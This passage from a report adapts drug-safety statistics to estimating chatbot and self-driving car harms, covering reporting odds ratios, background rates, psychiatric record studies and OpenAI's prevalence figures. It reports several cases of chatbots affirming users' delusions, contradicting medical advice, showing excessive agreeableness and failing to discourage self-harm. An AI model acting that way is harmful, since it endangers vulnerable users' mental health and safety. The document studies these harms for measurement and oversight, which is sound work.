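A handful of reports can still be enough if the reaction is rare and distinctive. Three well-described cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis after the same new medicine would be alarming even if doctors had failed to report 50 others. Reyes, Kortepeter and Muñoz, writing about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), say such reports have played a vital part in detecting serious skin reactions and adding warnings to labels. The method works less well for a common illness, because a heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other heart attack.

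### How publicity and rules change reporting

In October 2020 South Korean media reported a series of deaths among people who had just had a flu vaccine. *Impact of Media Coverage on Influenza Vaccine Coverage in Elderly Individuals* (Kwon, Choe and colleagues, 2021) found that the authorities received 2,059 reports of adverse events after flu vaccination that season, compared with between 54 and 170 in earlier seasons. Reports rose at least twelvefold even though the share of older people who had the vaccine fell from about 84 to 74 percent. Investigators examined 108 of the reported deaths and found no plausible causal link in any of them. Publicity may not explain every extra report, since the press had also covered a failure to keep some of the vaccine cold, but it is hard to see what else could have had such a large effect.

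A change in the rules can also raise the number of reports. From November 2017, drug companies had to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the EU's database. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, divided German reports by the number of patients with prescriptions. The rate rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, but the rate of serious reports stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 until 2020, so the medicines had not become twice as dangerous. AI regulators could recognise a jump caused by new reporting duties by counting serious and minor incidents separately.

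### Finding a signal in a table of reports

A regulator can't calculate a drug's risk from spontaneous reports, but it can check whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on that drug. The table sorts 101,000 hypothetical reports.

| | Liver injury | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 (*a*) | 970 (*b*) |
| All other drugs | 1,000 (*c*) | 99,000 (*d*) |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a report concerns liver injury in the two rows:

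**reporting odds ratio = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = (30 × 99,000) / (970 × 1,000) ≈ 3.1**

The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), here 0.19, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.4. A common rule flags a drug-reaction pair as a "signal" when the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports. A signal means that someone should read the 30 reports.

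General under-reporting doesn't affect the ratio. If doctors reported reactions to drug X half as often as reactions to other drugs, *a* and *b* would both halve and the ratio would stay at 3.1. But the ratio doesn't measure risk, because the table doesn't include how many people took each drug. The same reports would give a ratio of 3.1 whether 10,000 or 10 million people had taken drug X, although the risk to each person would be a thousand times higher in the smaller group.

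Selective reporting can inflate or hide a signal. If news about liver injury raised the number of reports from 30 to 90, the ratio would rise to 9.2 even with no additional injuries. If a scare about nausea brought in 2,000 extra reports of it on drug X, the ratio would fall to exactly 1 and the liver signal would disappear.

Anyone who received complaints about many chatbots could build the same table, with products in place of drugs and delusions in place of liver injury. It might show that one product, or one version of it, drew an unusually large share of complaints about delusions. It couldn't reveal a danger common to all chatbots, because no product would stand out.

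### How many cases to expect by coincidence

Once there is a signal, the next step is to calculate how many cases would have occurred among the same people without the exposure:

**expected cases = people exposed × background rate × time at risk**

Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, is the classic example. In 1976 the United States suspended mass vaccination against swine flu after an unexpected increase in cases of the syndrome, as *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* recounts. Shortly before another swine flu vaccine came into use in 2009, *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black, Eskola and colleagues, 2009) estimated how many cases to expect from coincidence alone.

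The US background rate is 1 to 2 cases per million people per month. If 100 million people had the vaccine and doctors looked for cases in the six weeks after each dose, the time at risk would be about 150 million person-months. Between 150 and 300 people would then develop the syndrome even if the vaccine were harmless. Black and colleagues put the number at 200 or more, and pointed out that press reports of even a fraction of these cases would probably cause intense public concern.

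The background rate has to match the people exposed. Black and colleagues list about 10 cases per 100,000 a year among Finnish men aged 65 or older and fewer than 5 among British men of that age. Applying the British rate to older Finnish men would make an ordinary year look like a doubling of the risk.

The method also needs a reasonably complete count of observed cases, which spontaneous reports don't provide. Suppose 225 coincidental cases occur and doctors report 6 percent of them, or about 14. If the vaccine doubled the number of cases, doctors would report 27, still far below the expected 225. A report count below the expected number of cases is therefore not reassuring, although a count above it would be a serious warning.

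The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has a known side effect, a shortage of blood platelets, which it causes after about 2.6 of every 100,000 doses. About 134,400 one-year-olds in Ontario have their first dose each year, so the vaccine should cause 3.5 cases a year. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest* (Wormsbecker, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) found that the province's surveillance system had received no report of such a case in 2015 or 2016.

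### Four deaths in Israel

In October 2006 four people in Israel died shortly after getting a flu vaccine. The health ministry suspended the vaccination campaign on 22 and 23 October, according to WHO's *Fatal adverse events following influenza vaccination in elderly population* (2007). All four had chronic illnesses, and investigators found no sign that the vaccine had killed them. The campaign resumed, but far fewer people than usual got vaccinated.

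Black and colleagues use the case to show why background rates matter. They write that more than 1 in 1,000 patients of this kind die each week, so about 20 deaths within 24 hours of vaccination might be expected by chance. They don't show how many vaccinated people this estimate assumes. Ynetnews' *Deaths linked to flu vaccine* reports that the health minister mentioned 140,000 vaccinations at the time, which would give the same result (140,000 × 0.001 ÷ 7 = 20).

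That estimate is probably too high. *Deaths following influenza vaccination* (Kokia, Silverman and colleagues, 2007) used data from a large Israeli health organisation to count deaths among vaccinated people aged 55 and over. Only 0.01 to 0.02 percent died within seven days, a tenth to a fifth of the rate that Black and colleagues used. At those rates, 14 to 28 of 140,000 people would die within a week and 2 to 4 within a day.

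The comparison therefore depends on when the deaths occurred. WHO says they came between three hours and six days after vaccination, a period in which well over four deaths would be expected by chance. Black and colleagues say all four came within 24 hours, when chance would produce about four, so the margin is much smaller than their own figure of 20 suggests. Coincidence remains the best explanation either way.

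Three of the dead had been to the same clinic. Laboratory tests of the vaccine ruled out a bad batch there, which a national calculation can't do. Black and colleagues warn that coincidental cases will sometimes cluster in one place, so a cluster justifies an investigation but doesn't establish a cause.

Kokia's rates are lower partly because people close to death seldom get a flu vaccine. In South Korea, Kwon and colleagues found death rates among vaccinated older people roughly six to eight times lower than among the unvaccinated, a gap much too large for a flu vaccine to explain. A background rate from the general population would make the expected number of deaths too high and could hide a real danger. With chatbots, the error could easily go the other way. People who talk to one through the night may already be lonely, sleepless or unwell, so they might have more psychiatric crises than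 average even if the chatbot did no harm.

### Testing the method on harmless outcomes

In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured how often such comparisons give false alarms. They chose 93 conditions that no vaccine could plausibly cause. Using four large US databases of health records and insurance claims, they compared how often each condition occurred after several vaccines, including those for flu and HPV, with how often it had occurred in the general population a year earlier. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 5 percent of these conditions should be flagged by chance. The method flagged between 20 and 100 percent, depending on the vaccine, the database and the adjustments.

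When the researchers added simulated cases to create harms of known size, the comparisons missed at most 20 percent of them. So the method detects most harms, but many of its alarms are false. One likely reason is that people who go for a vaccination are in contact with doctors, who may diagnose other conditions. Another is that diagnostic habits change from year to year.

Adjusting for age and sex helped somewhat, but 12 of 13 analyses still flagged at least 40 percent of the harmless outcomes. Li and colleagues also calculated the background rate from the period after a random visit to a doctor, so that both groups had recent contact with healthcare. For the swine flu vaccine, this cut false alarms from 100 to 50 percent in one database but raised them from 50 to 80 percent in another. Combining the two adjustments worked better. In one database, for example, it cut false alarms for the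 HPV vaccine from 70 to 30 percent.

Only a technique called empirical calibration brought false alarms down to the intended level. It uses outcomes whose true answer is already known to estimate how far the method tends to err, then corrects new results for that error. If conditions the vaccine doesn't cause typically appear 1.4 times as common after vaccination, a ratio of 1.5 for a suspected side effect is only weak evidence that the vaccine causes it. With this correction, the method also missed more real effects.

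Researchers could use the same check on chatbots. If heavy users seemed to have more psychosis than expected, but also more appendicitis, the comparison would be flawed.

### Active surveillance

In active surveillance, investigators look for cases in a defined population instead of waiting for reports. The FDA's Sentinel system sends queries to insurers and health systems, which run them on their own data and return summary results. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC runs with several large healthcare organisations, links vaccination records to later diagnoses. CDC has used it with background rates to check the safety of HPV vaccines, an adult tetanus vaccine and various childhood vaccines.

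These systems record who had the exposure and when, so researchers can also compare people with themselves. In a self-controlled case series, researchers study only people who became ill and check whether the illness began more often in the weeks after exposure than at other times in the same people's lives. Lasting traits such as sex or a family history of illness then cancel out.

*Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* applied this design to 303 cases in seven European countries. At first, the syndrome appeared 3.5 times as common in the 42 days after vaccination. Adjusting for the time of year reduced the figure to 2.0, and allowing for the possibility that people avoid vaccination just after having the syndrome reduced it to 1.9. The lower end of the final confidence interval was 1.1, so a small real effect was possible but far from certain.

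The results of active surveillance also depend on who collects the data. In Spain, a network of neurologists never recorded more cases than the upper limit of the expected range during the same period, according to *Guillain-Barré syndrome following the 2009 pandemic monovalent and seasonal trivalent influenza vaccination*. The national hospital register generally showed higher rates and occasionally exceeded the limit.

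For AI, the main obstacle is measuring exposure. A health record shows the date of a vaccination, but it shows chatbot use only if the patient mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down.

### Coincidental psychosis among chatbot users

The formula for expected cases gives the number of chatbot users who would develop psychosis even without using chatbots. In the survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32 percent of US adults had used chatbots for health information. That is about 80 million people, and the number who use chatbots for any purpose must be higher. The incidence of first-episode psychosis varies with age, place and case definition, so the table uses three assumed rates.

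| Assumed first episodes per 100,000 adults a year | Coincidental cases among 80 million users, per year | In any 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12,000 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | 24,000 | about 2,000 |
| 60 | 48,000 | about 3,900 |

At the middle rate, about 460 American chatbot users would have a first psychotic episode every week even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mind. Many of them would have chat logs full of strange ideas, because people who are becoming psychotic talk about what preoccupies them. Journalists could find a new case every day for years without showing that chatbots cause psychosis.

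As with suicide, a real effect could go unnoticed in the national total. Suppose heavy use doubled the risk for 1 percent of these users. That would add 240 cases a year to the 24,000, an increase of 1 percent, and nobody knows the background rate precisely enough to detect it. Researchers therefore need to study heavy users separately.

Time at risk is also harder to define than for a vaccine. A vaccine dose has a date, but many people use a chatbot every day for years. Researchers could measure from the point when use rises sharply, but the rise may be an early symptom. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose doctors had already diagnosed psychosis when he began spending most evenings with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have affected his recovery, but it can't have caused the first symptoms if he started using it only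 afterwards.

### What health records show so far

Two teams have used computer searches to find notes that mentioned AI in the records of large psychiatric services, and then read those notes. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University searched records from the Central Denmark Region. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*.

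| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in psychiatric or behavioural care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Search | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings | AI-related keywords, keeping only patients with a psychotic disorder |
| Patients with relevant notes | 126 | 73 |
| Patients whose chatbot use looked harmful | 38 | 28 |
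| Share of all patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

The Danish share is five times as high as Vanderbilt's mainly because it covers every kind of psychiatric harm, including suicidality and eating disorders. Only 11 of the 38 Danish cases mainly involved delusions. Those 11 make up 0.02 percent of patients, which is close to the Vanderbilt figure. The Danish team also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or to feel less lonely.

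Neither percentage is a rate of harm among chatbot users. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the studies missed patients who used one without mentioning it, and nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's estimate of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but there is no reason to expect the two to match. Theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in a week.

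The trend in the notes is just as hard to interpret. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 (86 percent) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that made up 57 percent of the study. GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness could explain this, but so could growing use or more attentive clinicians. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard says that staff awareness probably accounts for part of the Danish increase, though he expects that many more cases have gone undetected.

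At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with harmful AI use were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis are especially vulnerable. But clinicians tend to take a fuller history from a new patient, which would make them more likely to hear about a chatbot. The raters judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

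The Danish authors wrote that clinical notes are no evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), omits that caution. Its AI-generated summary says the study found that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. It adds that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions and even suicides. The monitor thus records 38 patients, none of whom had a proven AI-related injury, as a single incident with an established cause.

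Østergaard's advice goes further than his data. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he argues that enough is known to call chatbot use risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia. That precaution is defensible, since a doctor can reasonably warn a patient before anyone has proved harm, but it doesn't provide a number for an indicator.

Single cases can offer detail that record searches lack. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, and some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The log dates the exposure and shows what the chatbot wrote, but the girl also had a fever and hadn't slept, so doctors looked for a physical cause too. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were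 corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), the diagnosis was drug-induced manic psychosis, but the chatbot also appeared to reinforce the delusions and contradict medical advice.

### What to record about AI

A useful report gives an outside reader enough information to judge whether the exposure could have caused the harm, but many drug reports don't. Of 999 Brazilian reports that Aung and colleagues mention, only 4.4 percent were complete enough to assess causation. In a Catalan sample of serious reactions, 17.5 percent of reports didn't say how long after taking the drug the patient fell ill. A longer form may not fix this, since only about 10 percent of reports were rated high quality in a Chinese study that required 65 items. The table adapts the most important items to chatbots.

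| Drug report | Equivalent for a chatbot | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the medicine | Product, model version and whether it remembered earlier chats | Whether one product or update stands out |
| Dose | Hours of use a day, and any recent increase | Whether harm is more common with heavy use |
| Time to onset | Dates of first use, first heavy use and first symptoms | Which came first |
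| Reason for treatment | What the person used the chatbot for | Whether distress led to the use |
| Other medicines and illnesses | Drugs, lost sleep, physical illness and earlier episodes | Other possible causes |
| Outcome after stopping | Whether symptoms eased without the chatbot, and what treatment the person had | Whether the chatbot kept the symptoms going |
| Who is reporting | User, relative or clinician | How to read the account |
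| Test results | The chat log, if the person agrees to share it | What the chatbot actually wrote |

A report needs to include the product and version so that analysts can calculate a reporting odds ratio, and the dates so that they can make comparisons over time. The chat log would often be the best evidence, but it is also the most private, so a report without one should still count.

A diagnostic code would instead let researchers search millions of records without reading the notes. A single code for "AI psychosis" would be a poor choice. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, points out that the term describes a sequence of events and isn't an established diagnosis. Clinicians would have to decide on the cause before entering the code, and those who believed in the condition would enter it more often.

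It would be better to leave the diagnosis of psychosis as it is and record chatbot use separately. The extra field would need at least four values: not asked, asked and no use, use without apparent harm, and use that may have made symptoms worse. The first two matter most because without them a blank field could mean either that the patient never used a chatbot or that nobody asked, and researchers couldn't calculate how common use is among people who become ill.

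Clinicians already hear about chatbots often enough that the question is worth asking. In an April 2026 American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 psychologists, three in four said patients had talked about using AI, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, collected data on chatbot use from consecutive patients at a German clinic over six months, so their data don't depend on which patients bring it up.

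If clinics put the same question to patients without psychosis, researchers could compare the two groups. Suppose 60 percent of people with a first episode had used a chatbot heavily in the three months before their symptoms began, against 50 percent of patients of the same age with a broken bone. The odds of heavy use would be 1.5 times as high in the first group (60/40 divided by 50/50). Loneliness or lost sleep might still explain the difference, and people may misremember when their symptoms began, but the comparison would at least measure exposure. In the first years, the counts would mainly reflect which clinics had started asking, so each count should come with the share of patients whom clinicians had asked.

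## Estimating exposure and harm from samples of AI use

A clinic has to ask patients how much they use a chatbot, but the company that runs the chatbot has a log of every conversation. A random sample of those logs could supply both the numerator of a harm rate (the harm) and the denominator (the exposure). Chatbot companies publish little data on either. Operators of self-driving cars publish much more, and Santoro calls self-driving the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist.

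### Crashes per mile

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars. A crash qualifies if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and it involved a death, a hospital admission, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist, or specified damage to property. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 qualifying reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4 even though the number of reports nearly doubled.

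The mileage is less certain than the count. Mengesha and colleagues had no complete official total for 2025, so they took milestones announced by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, and scaled them up using its share of the industry. They averaged two estimates of that share, 49 percent based on miles and 68 percent based on crash reports. Crash reports are a poor guide to miles because using them assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using only the 49 percent share and about 7.5 using only the 68 percent share, so it fell either way, by between a fifth and a half. NHTSA could remove most of this doubt by collecting mileage along with the crash reports.

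Comparing these rates with human ones is harder, because human drivers don't report every crash. Suppose police record 2 human crashes per million miles and robotaxi companies report 3, so the robotaxi rate looks 50 percent higher. If half of all human crashes go unrecorded, the true human rate is 4, and the robotaxi rate is 25 percent lower. The comparison therefore depends on an estimate of unrecorded crashes.

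Analysts can avoid that estimate by comparing only crashes that people would normally report. Waymo (2023) suggested this after its first million miles without a human driver, in which it had two collisions that met the threshold for a police report. But such crashes are rare, so the rate is uncertain. Two in a million miles is compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles.

Road type, traffic, weather and time of day also affect the comparison. Waymo uses a human benchmark that covers only surface streets. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them in the benchmark would make a car that drives mostly in cities look worse than it is.

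By the end of June 2026, Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than expected from the human benchmark, a reduction of 82 percent. Those figures imply about 185 crashes (0.7 per million miles), where human drivers would have had about 1,025 (3.8 per million miles). Waymo reports a 95 percent reduction in crashes with serious injuries, but that figure rests on very few events. Its results to March 2026 showed 47 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94 percent, which implies about three instead of the expected 50. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82 and 99 percent.

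The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, also found Waymo's cars safer. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) notes that Austin was an exception. Austin accounted for only 7 percent of the miles on Waymo's dashboard in March 2026, so a problem there would barely change an average across all five areas.

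Published crash rates for self-driving cars therefore include 5.4, 1.28 and 0.7 per million miles. The rates cover different companies and periods, and they also define a crash differently. Most of the federal reports concern property damage, while Waymo's 0.7 counts only injuries. Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. A reader could easily compare a human rate from one source with a robotaxi rate from another and get a meaningless answer.

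### How to sample conversations

People rarely report chatbot conversations that go wrong, so a company that wanted to estimate how often this happens would have to look for cases itself. It would start by sampling conversations at random from its logs, which avoids the selection bias of incident databases built from news reports. A classifier, usually a language model, would flag conversations that seem to fit the case definition. People would then read some of the flagged conversations and some of the unflagged ones to estimate how often the classifier was wrong.

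Two numbers describe the classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true prevalence, the classifier flags true cases and false ones in these proportions:

**flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

**true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

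Suppose a classifier with 80 percent sensitivity flags 0.15 percent of conversations, or 150 in every 100,000. The table shows how much the answer depends on specificity.

| Specificity | False flags per 100,000 conversations | True prevalence | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.19% | 100% |
| 99.95% | 50 | 0.13% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.06% | 33% |
| 99.85% | 150 | 0 | 0 |

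The estimate halves when specificity falls from 99.95 to 99.9 percent. At 99.85 percent, every flag could be a false positive. Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate less. If the classifier caught 60 percent of true cases instead of 80, the estimate in the second row would rise from 0.13 to 0.17 percent.

Reading 1,000 flagged conversations would distinguish those middle rows, because reviewers would confirm about 670 in one and 330 in the other. Missed cases are much harder to find. At 99.9 percent specificity, only about one in 8,000 unflagged conversations is a true case, so reviewers who read 10,000 might find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.03 percent of conversations could still be missed cases. Adding those to the 0.05 percent the classifier caught puts true prevalence between 0.05 and 0.08 percent. Reviewers could narrow the range by reading more of the conversations the classifier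 nearly flagged, where missed cases are likely to be, and giving each one less weight in the total.

The company also has to decide whether to measure the share of messages, conversations or users, because these are different rates. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide every night adds many messages and conversations to the count but only one user.

### What OpenAI has published

The table gives estimates of this kind for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, a little under the total in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

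| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. In the row on suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

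These rates of distress among users don't show that ChatGPT caused any of it. Much of the distress would exist without chatbots, like the coincidental cases of psychosis. The rates also don't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly figure would be 0.15 percent of users if the same people talked about suicide every week, and 7.8 percent if different people did so each week.

OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false flags to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. But it didn't publish the system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected its figures for errors. If 0.15 percent is the raw share that a classifier flagged, then with the error rates in the table above, the true number of users with signs of suicidal planning could be 500,000, 1 million or 1.5 million a week. In another post, OpenAI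 says that harmful content usually got past its safeguards because a classifier underestimated its severity, so missed cases are a real possibility too.

Human reviewers can't fully settle whether a classifier is right, because they sometimes disagree with each other. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, and the clinicians agreed with each other between 71 and 77 percent of the time. Some of what looks like classifier error may be disagreement about what counts as a case.

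OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable. Its later posts on the subject gave no new prevalence rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February and said that a court had combined several lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California. With that many users and these lawsuits, OpenAI has an obvious reason not to publish a new count of distressed users, though it hasn't said this is why.

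In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a starting level, this could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. The conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

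Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and under 2 percent of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If dependence comes from heavy use, the 2 percent matters far more than the average. If ChatGPT had 10 million teenage users, up to 200,000 of them could have such long sessions. OpenAI has also started Signals, a quarterly release of anonymised data on how people use its products. Signals could become a regular source of denominators for harm rates, but calculating those rates would also require counts of harm.

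### Asking an answerable question

When no company publishes a complete rate, analysts have to assemble one from partial sources. Mengesha and colleagues' procedure starts by defining four parts of the question: the subject at risk (S), the opportunity for harm (O), the risk event to count (R) and the timeframe (T). These fit the template "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For self-driving cars, the question is how many crashes with injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

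Writing the question down reveals choices that a headline would hide, but the question can be too narrow. For example, few entries in an incident database would fully match a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, while many would match in part, such as adult deaths or attempts that teenagers survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a large number of partial matches as a reason to broaden the question.

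The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as with crash reports.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts estimate a plausible range.
4. The evidence is too weak, and the analyst abstains.

The weaker of the two estimates determines how confident we can be in the result. For self-driving cars, the harm estimate is in the top tier but the exposure estimate is one tier lower, so confidence in the result is medium.

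Finally, the two trends together determine a class.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted protection |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: close monitoring | Receding: continue as before |

A fifth class, unclassifiable, covers trends that are flat or too uncertain to classify. To measure that uncertainty, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of random values within those ranges and counts how often each class comes up. For self-driving cars, 91 percent of the draws fell in the mitigating class. The analyst chooses the factors by judgement, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

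The classes describe a harm's direction but not its scale. A receding harm may still injure thousands of people, and a mitigating one may be growing in total. The classes also leave out harm that AI prevents. If each Waymo mile in the IIHS study replaced a mile of human driving, the cars prevented about 140 crashes, but the federal count would still include every crash they had. But robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and those miles don't replace human driving.

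### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm involve a chatbot encouraging them or failing to discourage them. They start with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, take the 18 percent who are American, and scale up using ChatGPT's share of traffic to all the main chatbots. They assume that 0.15 percent of the resulting users have a relevant conversation each week, then apply an estimate of how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly. The table shows the calculation for the first and last months.

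| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users, worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| US weekly users, all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 8% |
| Handled badly per week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

Over full years, exposure tripled to about 12 million conversations, while harm grew 1.7-fold to about 4 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell to roughly 0.55 of its former level. (The paper prints this ratio as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3.) The class is mitigating even though total harm is still rising.

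The bottom row of the table shows that, on these assumptions, chatbots handled about as many conversations badly each week at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2024. In between, the number peaked at roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, just before OpenAI replaced its default model. The yearly totals hide the later drop because they combine it with the climb. Mengesha and colleagues say that their classifier can't detect such reversals within a period. As a result, a regulator who read in January 2026 that harm was rising would have been about six months out of date.

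An error in the 0.15 percent figure would not change harm per conversation, because both harm and exposure are multiplied by it. If the true share were 0.06 percent, both totals would shrink by 60 percent. The fall therefore depends almost entirely on the estimates of how often ChatGPT responded badly.

Those estimates are weak because they come from test conversations that OpenAI chose as likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI states that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the level is almost certainly too high. The trend could still be right if failures in ordinary conversations fell in the same proportion as failures in hard ones. Some evidence supports this for the last step, from the first version of GPT-5 to the October update. The assumed failure rate drops from 20 to 8 percent, a 60 percent cut, which is close to the 65 percent cut OpenAI estimates in real traffic.

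The earlier and larger drop in the failure rate, from 60 percent with GPT-4o to 8 percent with the updated GPT-5, has less support. That is a cut of 87 percent, but when clinicians compared the same two models on 630 responses about self-harm and suicide, they found only 52 percent fewer undesired answers. With a 52 percent cut, the updated model would fail in 29 percent of hard conversations. Instead of falling by 45 percent from 2024 to 2025, harm per conversation would fall by 20 to 30 percent, depending on whether the improvement began in August or October.

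It is also doubtful that one company's rate applies to every platform. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 60 percent of users, and chatbots that play characters, which are popular with teenagers, are built to agree with people. If a third of conversations in 2025 took place on platforms where the failure rate never fell below 60 percent, harm per conversation would again fall only to 0.7. It would rise only if other platforms had become markedly worse.

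We can check the number of users against a survey. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Forty-nine percent (about 130 million adults) used chatbots, and 34 percent (about 90 million) used them at least several times a week. Adding teenagers would not bring the total close to 243 million. The most likely explanation for the gap is double counting, since someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts as a user of each. Pew's figure also has a weakness, because only about 3 percent of the people it originally approached ended up answering, though weighting corrects for some of the difference between respondents and the population.

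Growth may be overstated too. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 23 percent in early 2024 to 34 percent a year later and 44 percent in early 2026, although the wording of the question changed. That share less than doubled, while the estimate of weekly users grew sevenfold. The two could both be right, because people who already used chatbots probably used them more often, but the gap affects whether we can conclude that total harm rose. If harm per conversation fell to 0.55 of its old level, total harm rose only if exposure grew more than 1.8-fold.

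The evidence suggests that chatbots handled these conversations better in 2025 than in 2024, but it is unclear how much better, or whether total harm rose or fell. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the monthly share of bad responses in a random sample of real conversations.

### Incidents per unit of use

Some researchers try to correct the overall count of incidents instead of estimating one harm at a time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, divides an index of incidents involving the most capable AI by an index of its use. Each index combines several series, and the report recalculates the ratio with one or two of them left out to see whether the trend depends on them. This check is sensible, but it can't detect an error that all the series share, such as one caused by growing press interest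 in AI.

The choice of unit can also determine the result. The AI Incident Database's count grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. The next table divides that factor by three measures of how much AI use grew over roughly the same year or the following one.

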